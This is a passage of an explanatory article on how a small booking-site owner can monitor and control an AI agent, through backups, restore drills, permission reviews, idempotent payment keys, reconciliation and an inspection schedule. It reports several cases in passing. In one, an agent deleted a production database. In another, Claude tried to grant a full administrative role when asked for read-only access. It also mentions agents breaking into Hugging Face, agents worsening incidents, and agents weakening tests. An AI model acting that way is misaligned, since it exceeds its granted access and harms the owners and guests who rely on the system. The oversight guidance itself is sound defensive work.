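Railway keeps its daily copies for only six days, so they would be useless against more than half of such failures. It keeps weekly copies for 27 days, but they are up to seven days apart, so the oldest may be only 20 days old, and 14% of failures last longer than that. Keeping nightly copies for 60 days in the booking site's separate account would cover nearly all of these failures, but the owner would also have to protect 60 days of guests' personal data. An old copy is mainly useful for looking up the correct values, because restoring it whole would erase every booking made since.

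Improving each inspection shortens the delay more than inspecting more often. The mean delay falls from 10.5 days to 5.25 if the owner inspects twice as often, and to 3.5 if each inspection is certain to find the failure. The owner could raise $p$ by picking one booking of each kind, such as a long stay, a stay with a cleaning fee and a cancellation, instead of the latest seven.

The formula also assumes that each inspection has the same chance $p$ of revealing a failure, however many earlier inspections missed it. But if the owner always checks prices and never checks who can read the records, inspections might reveal one half of all failures every time and never reveal the other half. The average value of $p$ would still be 50%, but half the failures would last forever. The owner can avoid this by varying what each inspection covers.

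A weekly rhythm turns out to be about right for prices. If an inspection costs $C$, failures begin $\lambda$ times a day and each costs $D$ a day until somebody finds it, the total cost is lowest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{C}{\lambda D\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

The site takes 12 bookings a day, so an average of 1.2 are long stays. The double discount loses $90 on each long stay, or $108 a day. If such a failure begins twice a year and each inspection costs $40 of the owner's time, the best interval between inspections is 6.7 days. An exposed guest list costs far more per day, so a program should test access every hour.

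### What 3,000 good actions prove

Some months without a disaster are weak evidence that the owner can safely drop the approvals. The $3/n$ limit that applies to Google's flawless cases applies here too. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and it follows from setting $(1-r)^n$, the chance of $n$ independent actions without a disaster at a true rate $r$, to 5%. After 3,000 actions without a disaster, which take 150 days at 20 actions a day, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a disaster every 50 days, on average. To be equally confident that the rate is below one disaster in ten years, the owner would need to see 219,000 actions without one, which would take 30 years.

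The actions also have to be of the same kind. If only ten of the 3,000 were deletions, those ten are the only evidence about deletions, and their failure rate could be as high as 26%. The conditions have to stay the same too. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in seven weeks in the spring of 2026, and each would have restarted the count. No small site can establish by experience that its agent will never delete the database, so the owner has to limit the damage with narrow credentials and a separate backup.

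### Restore drills and permission reviews

A restore drill on the booking site has four steps:

1. The owner takes a copy from the separate account and loads it into an empty database that has no connection to the live site.
2. They look up three recent bookings and compare them with the confirmation emails.
3. They start the website on the restored database and make a test booking.
4. They write down how long it took, then delete the restored data, because it contains guests' addresses.

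The drill would reveal empty backup files, a lost encryption key, or a restore that takes two days when the owner expected an hour. A program can do the first two steps every week. A person should still do the whole drill regularly, because they may have to do it without the agent in an emergency.

How often depends on how often backups break. Let $x$ be the average number of times they break between drills, and suppose every drill finds and repairs the fault. The chance that the backups are broken at a random moment, such as the moment of an accidental deletion, is

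$$1-\frac{1-e^{-x}}{x}$$

If a recovery procedure breaks at random once a year on average, and faults are found and fixed only during drills, it will be broken 37% of the time with yearly drills, 12% with quarterly drills and 4% with monthly drills.

In a permission review, the owner lists every credential, what it can do, which program or person uses it, and when they last used it. The owner deletes any credential without a current purpose, then tries it to confirm that it no longer works, which Cline's team failed to do. With such a review, PocketOS might have found the token that had more permissions than it needed.

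Agents can also create excessive permissions. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude, asked to arrange read-only access to billing data, tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked it. Without that block, the role would have stayed in place for 22.5 days on average under monthly reviews, each catching 80% of such mistakes. Temporary permissions should therefore expire automatically, and the review should look for any that don't.

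### Reopening after an outage

An outage disrupted Microsoft 365, which many organisations use for email and office work, for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the outage to two bugs. One had appeared the day before, but the other had gone undetected for three months. Deutscher writes that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. WBEN's *How the Microsoft outage impacted Western New York* reports that this is roughly the number of paid subscriptions and that the number of people affected is unclear. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent caused the outage.

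After Microsoft began to recover from an outage, the city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, checked its online services and reopened them one by one, according to *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion column in Eurasia Review. Online payments and some applications stayed closed over the weekend, though residents could pay bills at the counter. The services were running again by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. Life.ru's *Сбой Microsoft парализовал работу госучреждений Новой Зеландии*, a Russian news report, also describes the council switching off online payments while it continued to serve people in person. Neither account explains what the council checked.

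The caution makes sense because a provider can report that its service works again without knowing which of its customers' transactions went through. On the booking site, this could happen to a payment:

1. The site asks the payment provider to charge a guest $900.
2. The provider charges the card.
3. The connection fails before the confirmation arrives, so the booking still reads "awaiting payment".
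4. The connection returns. The agent finds an unfinished task and sends the request again.
5. The provider treats it as a new purchase and charges another $900.

A unique request key prevents a repeated payment request from charging the customer twice. Before the first attempt, the site creates a key such as "booking-4417-payment", saves it with the booking and sends it with every attempt. When the provider receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first charge instead of charging again. Engineers call such a request idempotent, which means that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

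The key works only if the agent reuses it. An agent that builds a new request after the outage may also create a new key, so the key should come from the booking record, not the agent. The provider also has to store the key until the agent retries. If it deleted keys after 24 hours, they could expire during an outage like Microsoft's.

A key also doesn't show what people did in the meantime. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital whose purchasing agent sends an order just before the connection drops. An employee phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a truck, but the agent's record still lists the order as unconfirmed. If the employee had placed a second order by phone, no key would have linked it to the first. An old approval may also no longer apply, for example if a guest has since cancelled.

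The owner therefore needs reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same events. On the booking site, the two records are the bookings table and the payment provider's list of charges.

| Booking record | Provider's record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| $900 paid | One charge of $900 | Nothing |
| Awaiting payment | One charge of $900 | Mark as paid, and do not charge again |
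| $900 paid | Two charges of $900 | Refund one |
| $900 paid | No charge | Find out why before contacting the guest |
| $810 paid | One charge of $810 | Nothing, although the price is wrong |

A program can make this comparison every day and send the owner any mismatches. It would miss the error in the last row, because both records contain the same mistake, so someone still has to work out some prices by hand.

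After an outage, the site can restore its pages first, then bookings, then payments. The agent can read everything and list the mismatches, but it regains write access last, after the owner has resolved them. The control that suspends write access must not depend on the failed service.

### Who can still repair the site by hand

An owner who has left the site to an agent for a year may no longer know how to repair it. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem among operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest, which are the hardest, to operators. Operators rarely practise, so their skills fade, but they must take over when something unusual has gone wrong. They are also poor at watching a system in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation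 may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

Google disagrees, at least for its own engineers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the manual skills "unscalable" and want engineers to become "architects of AI safety", who set limits for agents and verify the data used to test them. Their objection to manual work is reasonable, because no team can repair systems by hand when agents change them at four times the old rate.

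But Google's design still relies on those skills whenever Actus needs an engineer's approval or AI Operator hands over an incident. Both happen in unusual situations, as Bainbridge described. Google's current engineers learned the work before agents did it, but it is unclear where their successors will learn it. Her argument is the stronger one for a small company, whose owner needs to practise only a few things, such as suspending the agent, restoring the database and redirecting the domain name.

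People also disagree about who should answer an alarm first. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies set their alarms to go off rarely to avoid waking engineers too often. An agent can be alerted far more often, so it could investigate thousands of weak signals, such as a gradual 3% rise in response time. It would fix what it can and page a person only for a new problem, with the evidence already gathered. Tane is building a company based on this idea.

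Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents well but worries about the one they can't handle. Tane assumes that the agent will then call a person, but it may instead try several repairs that make things worse. People who join after that have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent, which may still be acting against them. Hochstein points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as proof that agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would.

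SRE-Marathon gives some support to Hochstein's fear, because with one of its two models, five of nine agents left users worse off than if the agents had done nothing. Under Tane's plan, the agent ends each investigation by proposing a code change, which the engineer approves or rejects. Frequent requests of this kind may cause the same approval fatigue as permission prompts.

Anthropic's approach to its own build pipeline falls between these two positions. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude investigates incidents first and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, but a person must approve every code change. The article does not report how often the first analysis is right. The engineer who built the system also runs a separate agent that gradually switches new features on or off, so part of the live system can change without a new code approval.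 That agent runs under the engineer's own credentials, which Google's rules forbid.

On the booking site, the agent can respond to alarms before the owner does if fixed code limits its work on each incident, perhaps to two attempts or 20 minutes. After that, the gateway suspends the agent's write authority and sends the owner a list of everything it changed. The owner still has to work out what is wrong with the site, but the agent is no longer adding to the damage.

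Tane sensibly suggests first giving an agent read-only access to the noisiest alarm and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. Ten alarms in that time would be enough to reject a bad agent but too few to approve a good one.

### A schedule for the booking site

The times below are estimates for a site with 12 bookings a day and one owner, on top of the automated monitoring.

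| Check | Frequency | What it catches | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read complaints and alarms | Daily | Failures that guests or programs have noticed | 5 minutes |
| Work out the price of at least seven bookings by hand, and go through the reconciliation mismatches | Weekly | Wrong prices, missing or duplicate payments | 25 minutes |
| Read the list of changed tests and two of the agent's changes, chosen at random | Weekly | Weakened tests, changes nobody asked for | 20 minutes |
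| Approve rare and irreversible actions | On request, about twice a month | A disastrous deletion, message or permission | 10 minutes each |
| Answer one fake request | Monthly, at a random time | Approval out of habit | 1 minute |
| Restore drill | Monthly | Empty, incomplete or unusable backups | 45 minutes |
| Permission review | Monthly | Forgotten tokens, temporary access that never expired | 30 minutes |
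| Run the site for two hours without the agent | Quarterly | Faded skills, tools that depend on the agent | 2 hours |
| Reconcile before returning write authority | After each serious outage | Duplicate or half-finished work | 1 to 2 hours |

Without outages, these checks take about eight hours a month. An owner with less time should first cut the reading of randomly chosen code, because that check is the most likely to turn into approval without thought. The restore drill should be cut last, because it protects against accidents that the other checks don't cover.

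Checks should also become more frequent after a change of model, a new permission or a major new feature, because the agent's earlier record no longer applies. The owner might then check prices every day for two weeks. Before a long holiday, the owner needs either a second person to do the weekly inspection or a temporary limit on what the agent may change. Inspecting every 14 days instead of every seven would double the mean delay in finding a wrong price, from 10.5 days to 21.
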